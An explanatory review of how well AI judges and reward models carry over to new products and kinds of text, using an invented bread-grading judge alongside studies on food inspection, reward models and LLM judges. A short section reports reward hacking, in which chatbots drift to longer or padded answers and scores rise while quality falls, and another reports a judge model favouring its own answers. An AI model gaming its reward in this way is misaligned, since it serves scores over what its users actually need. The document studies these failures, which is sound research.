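In every study that allows the comparison, the models' rankings held up better than the scale of their scores. The invented model that scored every baguette 2 points too high, for example, still ranked the baguettes correctly. But an error that varies from item to item damages both the ranking and the scale, as with pita and rice. Even a model that scores one food on the correct scale may rank different foods in the wrong order.

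The wine networks seem to have kept more of their scale than the food network did, possibly because laboratory instruments report pH and alcohol in the same units for every wine, while a photograph contains no units. The sourdough judge would fall between the two. Its pH readings would mean the same for a baguette, but its measurements of holes in the crumb would depend on the camera's distance unless someone put a ruler in the picture.

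In most of these tests, the correct verdict had the same meaning for both products. The target was grams for every food in Lian's study and newtons per millimetre for every peach in Wang and colleagues' study, and a scratch is a defect on any bottle. The models failed because the link between the cues and the verdict changed, or because a cue was missing. With bread, the standard would change too, since a baguette expert and a sourdough expert look for different things. The results for photographs and bottles may therefore overstate how well a model would transfer from one bread to another. Wine tasters are a better comparison, because they may judge red and white by different standards. The older experiments with Amazon reviews are closer to the photograph tests, because the verdict keeps much the same meaning across products.

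Most of the studies also aim to present a new method, which affects what they report. Wang and colleagues give detailed results for the retrained network but none for the original one on Baifeng peaches. Li and colleagues compare 23 detectors on new bottles but not on familiar ones. Such studies are more useful for choosing between methods than for estimating how much accuracy a user loses by moving to a new product.

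Pass marks get even less attention. *Non-Destructive Sensing and Intelligent Quality Prediction During Fruit Drying* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 275 publications, gives an example of why a pass mark may not transfer between products. Heating fruit produces compounds such as 5-hydroxymethylfurfural, which forms from sugars and can indicate heat damage. The amount of these compounds helps to assess damage within one product and one drying process, but it varies so much with the fruit, treatment and storage that the reviewers see no basis for a common threshold across fruits. They also note that dried fruits with the same moisture content can have very different textures, so a moisture limit that guarantees crispness in one fruit may not do so in another.

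Zhang and colleagues consider moisture loss and surface appearance the easiest qualities to track with instruments as fruit dries. Texture and flavour are harder because the signals depend more on the fruit's internal structure or on how people perceive it. If bread is similar, an AI judge's estimate of crust colour should transfer to baguettes more easily than its estimate of taste.

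## Do reward models carry over to new kinds of text?

Chatbot developers face the bread problem too, but their product is writing. A reward model may learn from people's choices between everyday answers and then have to score poems, legal arguments or proofs. Its mistakes do more damage than a defect detector's, which affect only the bottles being inspected. Training makes a chatbot more likely to give the kinds of responses its reward model scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake.

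The invented sourdough judge shows how this amplifies an error. Suppose a bakery starts from baguette A, with 7 for crumb openness, 2 for acidity, 5 for darkness and 9 for crispness, and keeps changing its recipe to raise the judge's score. Opening the crumb from 7 to 10 raises the judge's score from 5.1 to 6.6 and the baguette expert's from 8.1 to 9.3. The crumb is now at the top of the scale, so the bakery turns to acidity. Raising that from 2 to 10 lifts the judge's score to 9.0 but lowers the expert's to 6.9, which is less than the original baguette scored. The crust could also go soft without lowering the judge's score, because the judge gives crispness no weight.

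Ackermann and colleagues try to correct this shift in chatbots with importance weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that training can push a chatbot towards styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the preference data, so there is little evidence of how they should be scored. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. Some chatbots learned to write longer answers. Some models trained on mathematics added correct but needless steps, or left out nearly all steps, without getting more answers right. In another experiment, one model repeatedly revised its text to satisfy a second model, and the scores kept rising while the real quality fell.

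Most of the results below are accuracies at ranking fixed sets of responses, which nobody had optimised to score well on the reward model. They therefore overstate how well the reward model would work in training. Accuracy on pairs of responses can be a poor predictor even for the simpler task of picking the best of several responses. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which reward models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used pairwise test, had rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 with how well the models picked the best response.

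### Following instructions or sounding familiar

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts to find out what reward models learn from good and bad responses to instructions. Each shift has a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. Every item has an instruction, a response that follows it and a response that doesn't. ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets in full, 11 came from existing collections, and the other 33 mix the two. In most of those 33, ChatGPT wrote only the bad responses. An undergraduate checked samples from seven datasets and agreed with 93.8% of the labels.

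Many of the shifts are just large changes, such as from Python programming to American history, from easy problems to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The rest test whether a reward model has learned a particular wrong rule. In one of these, the source dataset contains ordinary instructions and exam questions, and the target dataset contains instructions that mention a reward for disobeying them. A simplified example is an instruction to name a barking animal without using capital letters, with a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The good response is "dog" and the bad one is "DOG".

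The training data fit the rules "prefer the response that follows the instruction" and "prefer what an agreeable person would write" equally well, because an agreeable person usually does as asked. The rules favor different responses only when such a person has a reason to disobey, as in these test items, which were chosen to expose the ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem as underspecification.

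Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, as a reward model. The long-distance shifts gave good results. After training on Python programming, the model reached 84% on American history (an appendix gives 90%). On the probing shifts it often did badly, including after training on the same narrow subjects:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of choosing the more predictable text | Accuracy after training on the test's own kind of item |
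|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | Answers that pander to the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |
| Python programming | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Python programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people get wrong | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| American history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |

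Most of the studies of food and factory goods lacked a result like the one in the last column. It shows that the model could sort these items almost perfectly after seeing others like them, so the items weren't too hard for it. (Clymer and colleagues warn that this column can overstate a model's ability, because the model may pick up new shortcuts from the target items.) Accuracies of 12% and 13% are far below guessing, so the model had learned a rule that usually gives the wrong answer on those items, as the sourdough judge's weight on acidity does for baguettes.

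The fourth column comes from a rule that needs no preference training. It picks the response to which a language model without such training assigns the higher probability, usually the one more like text on the internet. Across all the shifts, the trained reward model matched this rule on 70% of the items and the correct label on 66%. Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to favour the kind of persona found in internet text over following the instruction. People on the internet are mostly helpful, but they also share misconceptions and would probably take the $100.

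It is less clear why this happens. Reward models may use predictability as a shortcut, since the predictable response was the right one in 78% of the source items for the long-distance shifts and 67% for the probing ones. If so, they should rely on it most after training on data where it works best, but the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training makes reward models favor whatever was common in the text they first learned from, such as helpfulness, though they consider their evidence for this weak too.

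As models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), their accuracy rose on the long-distance shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones. The larger models also made more of the mistakes that the predictability rule makes.

Including six target items among the 650 training items completely changed the result for many shifts, much as a few randomly placed coins corrected the CoinRun agent. Reliance on length was harder to correct. In one source dataset the good response was always the shorter one, and in the target it was always the longer one. The published figures imply that the ordinary reward model got almost none of the target items right. It still judged by length when 10% of its training items came from the target dataset, perhaps because it could memorise those items as exceptions and keep using length for the rest.

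Clymer and colleagues also tried methods that read a verdict from the model's internal activity instead of retraining the model. On the 15 hardest shifts, the best of these methods did better on average than ordinary training, but on six of those shifts it still did only as well as guessing or worse.

These findings concern models that are now three years old and were trained on very little preference data. Liu and colleagues mention a more recent effort with 15 million preferences. But more data of the same kind may not help, because instructions that people would like to disobey are rare in ordinary use.

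### New wording and new subjects

Texts can be unfamiliar in their wording or in their subject. Even small changes in wording can lower a reward model's accuracy. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues report, a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar questions and responses. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% when the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and to 70.3% when the questions were translated into other languages.

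How much the wording matters depends on how the model computes its score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two designs that can start from the same language model and learn from the same preferences with the same Bradley–Terry formula. An *explicit reward model* takes the hidden representation, a long list of numbers that the language model computes from the question and response, and scores it with a weighted sum:

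$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u_1h_1 + u_2h_2 + \dots + u_Dh_D,$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the response, each $h$ a number in the representation and each $u$ a weight. An *implicit reward model* has no separate scoring stage. Its score depends on how much more likely the response has become since training began:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

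where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained language model gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed number. If training doubles a response's probability from one in a million to two in a million, its score is 0.69β. A chatbot trained directly on preferences can therefore serve as a reward model without any alteration.

The difference shows when a response is reworded without changing its meaning. If people prefer the response "this loaf is underbaked", training an implicit model on that choice raises the probability of those particular words. "The bread needs longer in the oven" means much the same but uses different words, so its probability may stay the same or even fall. Training an explicit model changes how it scores a region of the hidden representation, so both sentences' scores rise if the language model represents them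 similarly.

Razin and colleagues tested this on six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained both designs on UltraFeedback, a large collection of preferences between chatbot answers. On paraphrased or translated responses, the explicit models were more accurate in most comparisons. On two datasets of mathematics and one of computer code, the implicit models did as well or better. The explicit design's advantage probably disappears there because a solution to an equation doesn't have the same meaning as any chatbot answer in the training data. These results only compare the designs with each other, so an implicit model that matches an explicit one on mathematics could still be inaccurate.

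Some researchers had suspected another cause. An implicit model can also write responses, so it might have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a closed route that visits every point of a network once. Their implicit model never produced a correct route, but it still told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

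Liu and colleagues cite another study in which implicit models lost up to 7% in accuracy when a different language model had written the responses. A developer who expects the same questions with differently worded answers therefore has a reason to choose an explicit model. For a new subject, what the training data covered matters more than the choice between explicit and implicit models.

### Graders trained on mathematics

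Process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the whole, offer a cleaner test of a new subject. Most of them are trained on mathematics. Liu and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that these models carry over to physics and chemistry but do significantly worse in subjects such as psychology and history. The underlying study, *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used a less direct measure than grading accuracy.

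They gave a language model about 150 multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects and had it write many solutions to each. The simplest way to settle on an answer is a majority vote. With a grader, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score, which here is the lowest score of any of its steps. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.7 to 0.7. A good grader should therefore get more questions right than the plain vote. With 16 solutions per question, two graders trained on mathematics changed the results as follows:

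| Subject | Majority vote | Change with Math-Shepherd | Change with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The Qwen grader's results fit the summary well, with clear gains only in subjects where solutions involve calculation. Math-Shepherd's results fit less well, since it helped more in physics than in mathematics and nearly as much in law as in chemistry. With 150 questions, a gain of 3 points is only four or five more correct answers, so the order of subjects with similar gains is not very reliable. But both graders helped little or not at all in psychology, history, biology and philosophy, and that agreement is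 more convincing than the result for any single subject.

A grader can also fail to help because the correct answer rarely appears among the solutions, but that wasn't the main problem in law, where the majority vote was weakest. VersaPRM, a grader that Zeng and colleagues trained on solutions from all 14 subjects, improved on the majority vote in law by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen grader.

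Zeng and colleagues checked whether the variety of subjects was responsible by training one version on the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all the subjects. The mixed version did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Since both versions had seen the same style of question, familiarity with the format can't explain the difference. But VersaPRM was trained on questions from every subject it was tested on, so the result shows that one grader can learn many subjects, not that it can judge a subject it wasn't trained on.

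The labels for all these subjects came from a larger language model, which looked for the earliest mistake in each solution. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the labels were right. When they stopped giving the larger model definitions of good and bad steps and the correct answer, its agreement on solutions initially labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%. Extending a grader to a new subject this way therefore requires questions with known answers, which are easier to find for law exams than for essays.

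A change in difficulty can reduce a grader's accuracy less than a change in subject. According to Liu and colleagues, graders trained on school-level mathematics become less accurate on competition problems but can remain useful. In one experiment in the survey, graders trained on easier problems improved results on harder ones by 8 to 10% over a majority vote.

### What is left when the mistakes are gone

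Mathematics has a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the grader, but creative writing does not. Reward models can reach 95% on RewardBench, but many of the bad responses in that benchmark contain factual errors, unsafe content or ignored instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward models perform when neither of the two texts being compared has such faults.

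WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every writing task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the task. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 for original work fit for publication and 2 for competent but predictable writing. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

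The filtering was probably not perfect. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so some differences in length must have remained. The typical rejected Chinese text scored only 1, a grade that covers rigid templates and awkward word choice, so some of the remaining differences may be faults that any careful editor would mark down.

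Even so, standard reward models, which output a score directly, averaged only 52.7%. *Generative reward models*, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, reach about 64.6% when averaged in the same way. The headline figure that Ying and colleagues report for them, 81.8%, is the score of one model in one language. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the two other generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. On average, then, the generative models' advantage is about 12 percentage points, less than half the headline gap of 29.

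The standard models also differ in ways their average doesn't show. RM-Mistral-7B chose correctly in 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, far more than luck would explain. AceMath-7B was built to grade mathematics, so a poor result on fiction was to be expected. Its English figures match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out the English results of these two models raises the standard models' average to 54.7%.

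### Can luck explain the spread between genres?

Scores for individual genres range from 18.2%, for AceMath on Chinese poetry, to 92%, for the strongest generative model on English poetry. Ying and colleagues see such differences between genres as evidence that reward models rely on rules of thumb for each genre rather than a general standard of good writing.

Poetry is weak evidence for that conclusion because it has so few pairs. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies only 11 pairs, and 18.2% is 2 out of 11. Coin tosses would give a result at least that extreme, in either direction, about once in 15 attempts. The scores imply 11 pairs for Chinese scripts, 13 for Chinese role-playing, 23 for English scripts and 25 for English poetry, while Chinese fiction has about 184.

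With samples of these sizes, a model that guessed at random on every Chinese pair would typically have scores in the eight genres with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The standard deviation for the standard reward models is about 11, so almost all of their unevenness in Chinese could be luck. In English, where the samples are larger, random guessing would give a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the standard models' range from about 7 to 13. Some of them probably do judge certain English genres better than others, but by less than their highest and lowest scores suggest.

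A small sample can also skew every model's score at once, because all the models judge the same pairs. Ying and colleagues tested 14 general-purpose language models too, and 13 of them scored below 50% on the 23 pairs of English scripts, while RM-Mistral-7B got 18 right. The general-purpose models may share a preference that the annotators didn't have, or these 23 pairs may be unusual. Finding out which would require testing on more scripts, because adding models would only produce more scores on the same pairs.

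A bakery that tests its AI judge on 11 baguettes of each variety would have the same problem. If the judge scored 2 out of 11 on one variety and 9 out of 11 on another, the bakery might conclude that the judge works only on the second, even though its accuracy is no better than chance on either.

### Does reasoning first help with unfamiliar text?

Writing out reasons before scoring could help a reward model adapt to new kinds of text, because the reasons can include the standard that applies to, say, a poem. Liu and colleagues gathered direct comparisons between reward models that write out reasons, called generative reward models, and standard ones built from the same language model. Each model had to select good solutions to problems, and the figures are the share of problems answered correctly after that selection.

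| Test | Relation to training | Standard | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic puzzles | Familiar | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Familiar | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Familiar | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Unfamiliar | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | Unfamiliar | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Physics (GPQA) | Unfamiliar | 64.0% | 73.0% |
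| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Unfamiliar | 62.0% | 66.0% |

Harder mathematics appears twice in the table because it was familiar in one study and new in the other. The generative models scored higher in every comparison. Their lead averages about 6 points on the familiar tests and about 5 on the unfamiliar ones, so they seem to be better graders in general. The table gives no sign that their scores drop less when the subject changes. Liu and colleagues took several of the figures from published graphs. Every test has definite right answers, so the results don't show whether reasoning helps with matters of taste outside a model's training. Generative models are also slower and more expensive to run.

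### New people with other preferences

Reward models can fail on a new dataset even when the task seems the same, because different people, following different instructions, chose the better responses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* measured this with several datasets of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A model's gain is the number of percentage points by which it beat its teacher, the weaker model whose verdicts it learned from.

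One model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data gained 1.48 points on new pairs from that dataset but only 0.52 on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. The paper's remedy is to keep a model's internal features close to their original state. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, this raised the gain on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. However, a model trained on HelpSteer3 with the same remedy beat its teacher by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback but fell 2.61 points behind it on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which a different group of raters labeled.

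*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why some training data carry over better. It argues that a reward model needs both large gaps between its scores for good and bad responses and training comparisons that connect to the kind in the test. The paper reports results on UltraFeedback for reward models trained on each of four datasets. Two of the datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, produced fairly large gaps but connected poorly to the test. The models trained on them did worse than one trained on SHP, which connected best. UltraFeedback's own training data gave the highest accuracy because they also produced much larger gaps than SHP.

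Importance weighting has a similar condition, and fails if the training data contains no examples like the new ones. But even good coverage doesn't help if the standard itself changes. A reward model that gives each response one fixed score can't match the preferences of two groups who disagree about which response is better.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test this directly. Their benchmark has 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The prompts express different preferences, so the best response depends on what the user wants, and each prompt also comes in two other wordings. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time. The models had to choose from a set of candidates rather than just two, so this score isn't equivalent to guessing, but the best model was still wrong in about half the cases. Unlike the sourdough judge, these models had the information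 they needed, because the prompt stated the preference.

A more hopeful approach is to show the reward model some of the new person's choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a person's preferences from a few examples, without retraining it for that person. A standard version of the model kept a systematic error when it saw only the choices, but it could adapt to preferences from unfamiliar domains once it also received the time each person took to choose. A quick choice probably indicates a strong preference, which the choice alone doesn't show. For the bakery, this would mean giving the judge a handful of the baguette expert's decisions and how long each one took.

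## Does a large general-purpose model avoid the problem?

Instead of training a judge, a bakery can send a photograph of a baguette to a large general-purpose model such as Gemini or GPT-5.5 and ask for a grade in words. Such a model is trained on a vast collection of text and images, which almost certainly includes material on both baguettes and sourdough. The bakery can also put the national contest's scoring grid into the prompt, the text sent with the photograph. It can then use the same model for either bread by changing the prompt.

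This partly answers the two-worlds objection from the theory, because a written baguette standard can tell the two worlds apart.

Even with the right standard, a model must also detect the features that the standard covers and weigh them as experts do. Suppose a general model uses the baguette expert's exact weights but receives only a photograph, which shows crumb openness and crust darkness but not acidity or crispness. Of the two invented baguettes, it puts the sour, soft B ahead of A by 0.2 points, because crust colour is the only visible difference. Over many baguettes, under the same assumptions as before, its ranking accuracy is about 68%, compared with 59% for the sourdough judge. Now suppose another model detects all four cues but has only been told whether each is good or bad, and weights them equally. Its accuracy is about 85%, so in this example missing information reduces accuracy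 more than crude weights do.

On the real grid, a photograph would likewise miss half the points, those for aroma, taste and chew, as well as those for crispness.

### Specialised judges and general ones

Some developers train smaller language models specifically to grade text. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared four of these specialised judges with GPT-4, then a leading general model. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus was trained to score a single answer, and Auto-J was trained to do both. In the table, the first two columns of results give accuracy and the last gives the correlation with the reference scores.

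| Judge | Comparing answers, JudgeLM's test | Comparing answers, PandaLM's test | Scoring single answers, Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at its own task of scoring single answers but failed at comparing two answers. Much of that failure came from the format of the question. When the researchers had Prometheus score each answer separately and compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose to 54.2%. GPT-4 supplied the reference verdicts for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests, so results on those tests measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. On PandaLM's test, which uses human verdicts, Auto-J did better than PandaLM itself. The results are therefore stronger evidence that specialised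 judges struggle with a new kind of question than that they struggle with new material.

Giving a specialised judge a written standard for baguettes may not help much, because the judge may not respond to it. Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompts to ask for a judgment of one particular quality, such as factual accuracy, and the specialised judges mostly judged as they had before. Auto-J spotted factual errors in answers to questions with 58.3% accuracy when the prompt asked for this and 59.6% with its usual prompt. On a safety test, however, the rewritten prompt raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

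The specialised judges also tended to prefer polished answers to correct ones. On four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer was more polished, they chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4.

These judges all date from 2023, and newer results are less one-sided. *JudgePanel* (2026) finds that specialised judges don't consistently beat general models. In one comparison, Llama-3.3-70B, a general model, scored higher than the specialised DeepSeek-GRM-27B on all four benchmarks, though it is more than twice as large. In another, a specialised judge a tenth of Llama's size beat it on most measures. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) still considers most specialised judges too limited for general use, and names Prometheus 2 as the only comparatively flexible one that accepts a user's own criteria.

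The training method seems to matter. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges of images and text on a pairwise format absent from their training. A judge trained to reproduce verdicts did poorly, even though the criteria were familiar. A judge trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reasoning its way to the right verdict, did much better.

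### What a judge loses when it learns something new

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, measured what training on one subject does to a judge's accuracy on others. They started from a general model with 7 billion parameters and trained it as a generative reward model to choose the better of two responses. These are its accuracies on RewardBench as they added subjects to the training:

| Subjects in training | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
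|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics made the judge better at grading code, where careful checking also helps, but slightly worse at grading safety. Adding code and safety to the training then lowered its mathematics score by almost 4 points. A bakery that further trained a general model on its sourdough verdicts could likewise make the model worse at judging baguettes.

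Su and colleagues suggest a remedy. They first train a separate specialist for each subject. A single student model then writes its own critiques, and the specialist for that subject supplies a correction at every word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word):

$$\text{signal} = \ln\frac{\text{specialist's probability for the word}}{\text{student's probability for the word}}$$

If the student gave a word a 20% chance and the specialist gives it 40%, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the specialist gives it only 5%, the signal is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. Ordinary training rewards only the final verdict, so a sound critique and a muddled one earn the same reward if both end in the correct choice.

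Mathematical critiques are long and made up 63% of the words, so the researchers also reduced the weight of mathematics. Without this step, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. They also gave the specialists written criteria for each subject, which the student didn't see. This raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points, so a written standard can help a judge during training as well as in a prompt.

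The finished judge averaged 79.5% on twelve tests in the three subjects, compared with 65.5% for the original model and 79.1% for the specialists. It gained much less outside those subjects. On ordinary chat, it scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the original model.

Its results were mixed on creative writing, where quality is largely a matter of taste, as in WritingPreferenceBench. It scored 52.3% at picking the best of several texts, 5.3 points more than a judge trained on all three subjects at once. It scored 65.0% at choosing between two texts, while the other judge scored 67.7%. The choice of judge for a new kind of writing could thus depend on whether the user wants to pick the best of several texts or compare two.

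### Showing the model an example

When a standard is easier to show than to describe, the prompt can include one or more solved examples. The model uses them without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. *Vision-Language In-Context Learning Driven Few-Shot Visual Inspection Model* (Ueno, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If the prompt gives the pair 4 and 2 with the answer 6, and then the pair 5 and 6, the model can answer 11 without being told to add.

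An example photograph works similarly. In one collection of factory photographs, good pills have red specks, which a model might mistake for a defect. A picture of a speckled pill with the verdict "no defect" shows that the specks are normal for this product. A bakery could likewise use a picture of a good baguette to show that a dusting of flour isn't a fault. Examples can also show where one grade ends and the next begins. *Privacy Preserving Ordinal-Meta Learning with VLMs for Fine-Grained Fruit Quality Prediction* (2025) puts 20 photographs of a fruit into the prompt, four for each of five stages from unripe to bad.

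Ueno and colleagues trained a vision-language model on 941 web photographs of defect-free and defective products in 84 categories. They tested it on two standard collections, MVTec AD with 15 products and VisA with 12. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 for guessing. Showing the model one example photograph raised the score from 0.519 to 0.804 on MVTec AD, but only from 0.429 to 0.479 on VisA.

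The averages hide large differences between products. The score rose from 0.540 to 0.947 for metal nuts and from 0.190 to 0.762 for one type of circuit board, but fell from 0.539 to 0.253 for candles. Examples tended to help less when a picture contained several objects. Some products, such as bottles and wood, were not new to the model because they also appeared among the web photographs.

The gain depended on which example the model received. For every item under inspection, the program picked the most similar of the other photographs of that product, so a user would need a stock of graded photographs. The score on MVTec AD was 0.475 when the example was a randomly chosen sound item and 0.279 when it was a random defective one, both lower than the 0.519 the model reached with no example. The most similar photograph probably often has the same verdict as the item, so copying that verdict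 might have done well too, but Ueno and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Examples can also make a model worse at judging text. When Huang and colleagues added a few random graded examples to the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test rose from 64.4% to 70.7%, but GPT-4's fell from 75.8% to 64.9%. A bakery therefore can't assume that showing its judge three graded baguettes has made the judge more accurate.

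*UniSpector* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built specifically to work from examples. The user marks a defect in up to five photographs, and the model looks for the same kind of defect in new ones. It compares the appearance of the marked area and the fineness of its texture. The texture measure ignores direction, so a scratch running across an item can match one running along it. During training, the model learns internal descriptions that are similar for defects of the same kind and clearly different for defects of different kinds.

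The results, on the same average-precision scale as those for the shampoo bottles, show how far this ability carries:

| Test | Average precision (50% overlap) |
|---|---|
| New kinds of defect, four datasets also used in training | 38 to 69 |
| Three datasets not used in training | 14, 15 and 33 |

For one of the familiar datasets, Kim and colleagues also trained a version on every kind of defect. That version scored 90.0, while the original model scored 69.1 on kinds of defect it knew only from the user's examples. The two tests don't cover the same defects, so the 21-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much the score drops when the model relies on examples. The researchers attribute the much lower scores on unfamiliar datasets mainly to differences in lighting, texture and cameras.

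Detectors that received a written description of the defect did far worse on the three unfamiliar datasets, scoring between 0 and 1.7. Kim and colleagues note that even specialists struggle to describe many industrial defects. The detectors were much smaller than today's general-purpose models, so this doesn't show that written criteria fail in general. But a baker who recognises a good crust may also struggle to describe it.

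Kim and colleagues removed the photographs of good products from the test, so the results don't show how often the model would report a defect in a product that has none.

### What a photograph or a recipe leaves out

General models have also had trouble with visible features of food. *SFOOD* (2025) tested seven vision-language models, including GPT-4o, on the condition of food in photographs. Their recall, the share of cases of each condition that they recognised, was between 0.40 and 0.68, while people reached 0.92. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But these models had trouble perceiving the food's condition, and a more detailed written standard would not have solved that.

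Judging features that aren't visible is a different difficulty. *FoodSense* (2026) has models rate a food's taste, smell, texture and sound from a photograph, with human ratings as the reference. A model can do this partly by relying on what is typical, for example that fresh baguettes are usually crisp. That may be enough to tell a baguette from a brioche, but not a crisp baguette from one that has gone soft overnight and looks the same.

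*The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies* (Torrico, 2025) went further and used no food at all. Torrico gave ChatGPT 3.5 fifteen brownie recipes and asked it to describe each brownie as if it were an experienced taster. Some recipes included conventional substitutes, and others included ingredients such as worm meal and fish oil. In a second prompt, Torrico gave the model its own description and asked it for a quality score out of 10.

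The unusual recipes scored between 8.5 and 9.5 and the others between 9.0 and 9.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody baked or tasted the brownies, so the study can't show whether the scores were right, although it seems unlikely that tasters would have liked all fifteen recipes almost equally. Torrico suggests that the model was so positive partly because most writing about food is favourable.

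The scoring method probably made this worse. The second prompt contained the description but not the recipe, so the model was grading its own appetising prose. ChatGPT 3.5 is also several generations old. A current model might be more critical of fish oil in a brownie, but it would still be predicting the taste from a list of ingredients.

### Current models compared with experts

Specialised fields offer a better test of how a model weighs information, because the model and the expert can read the same text. Missing information is then a less likely reason for a disagreement between them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had medical specialists compare answers to questions that clinicians had asked at work. Three leading models then made the same comparisons without knowing which system had written each answer.

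The study used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each model's ranking of the systems matched the specialists' ranking. Tau is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| AI judge | Average Kendall's tau | Share of pairs in the specialists' order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
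| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

The models generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which explains much of its low result. The models also reported larger differences between the systems than the specialists did. These were current models in June 2026 and must have been trained on a great deal of medical text, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. But they were given no examples of the specialists' verdicts, and might have done better with some.

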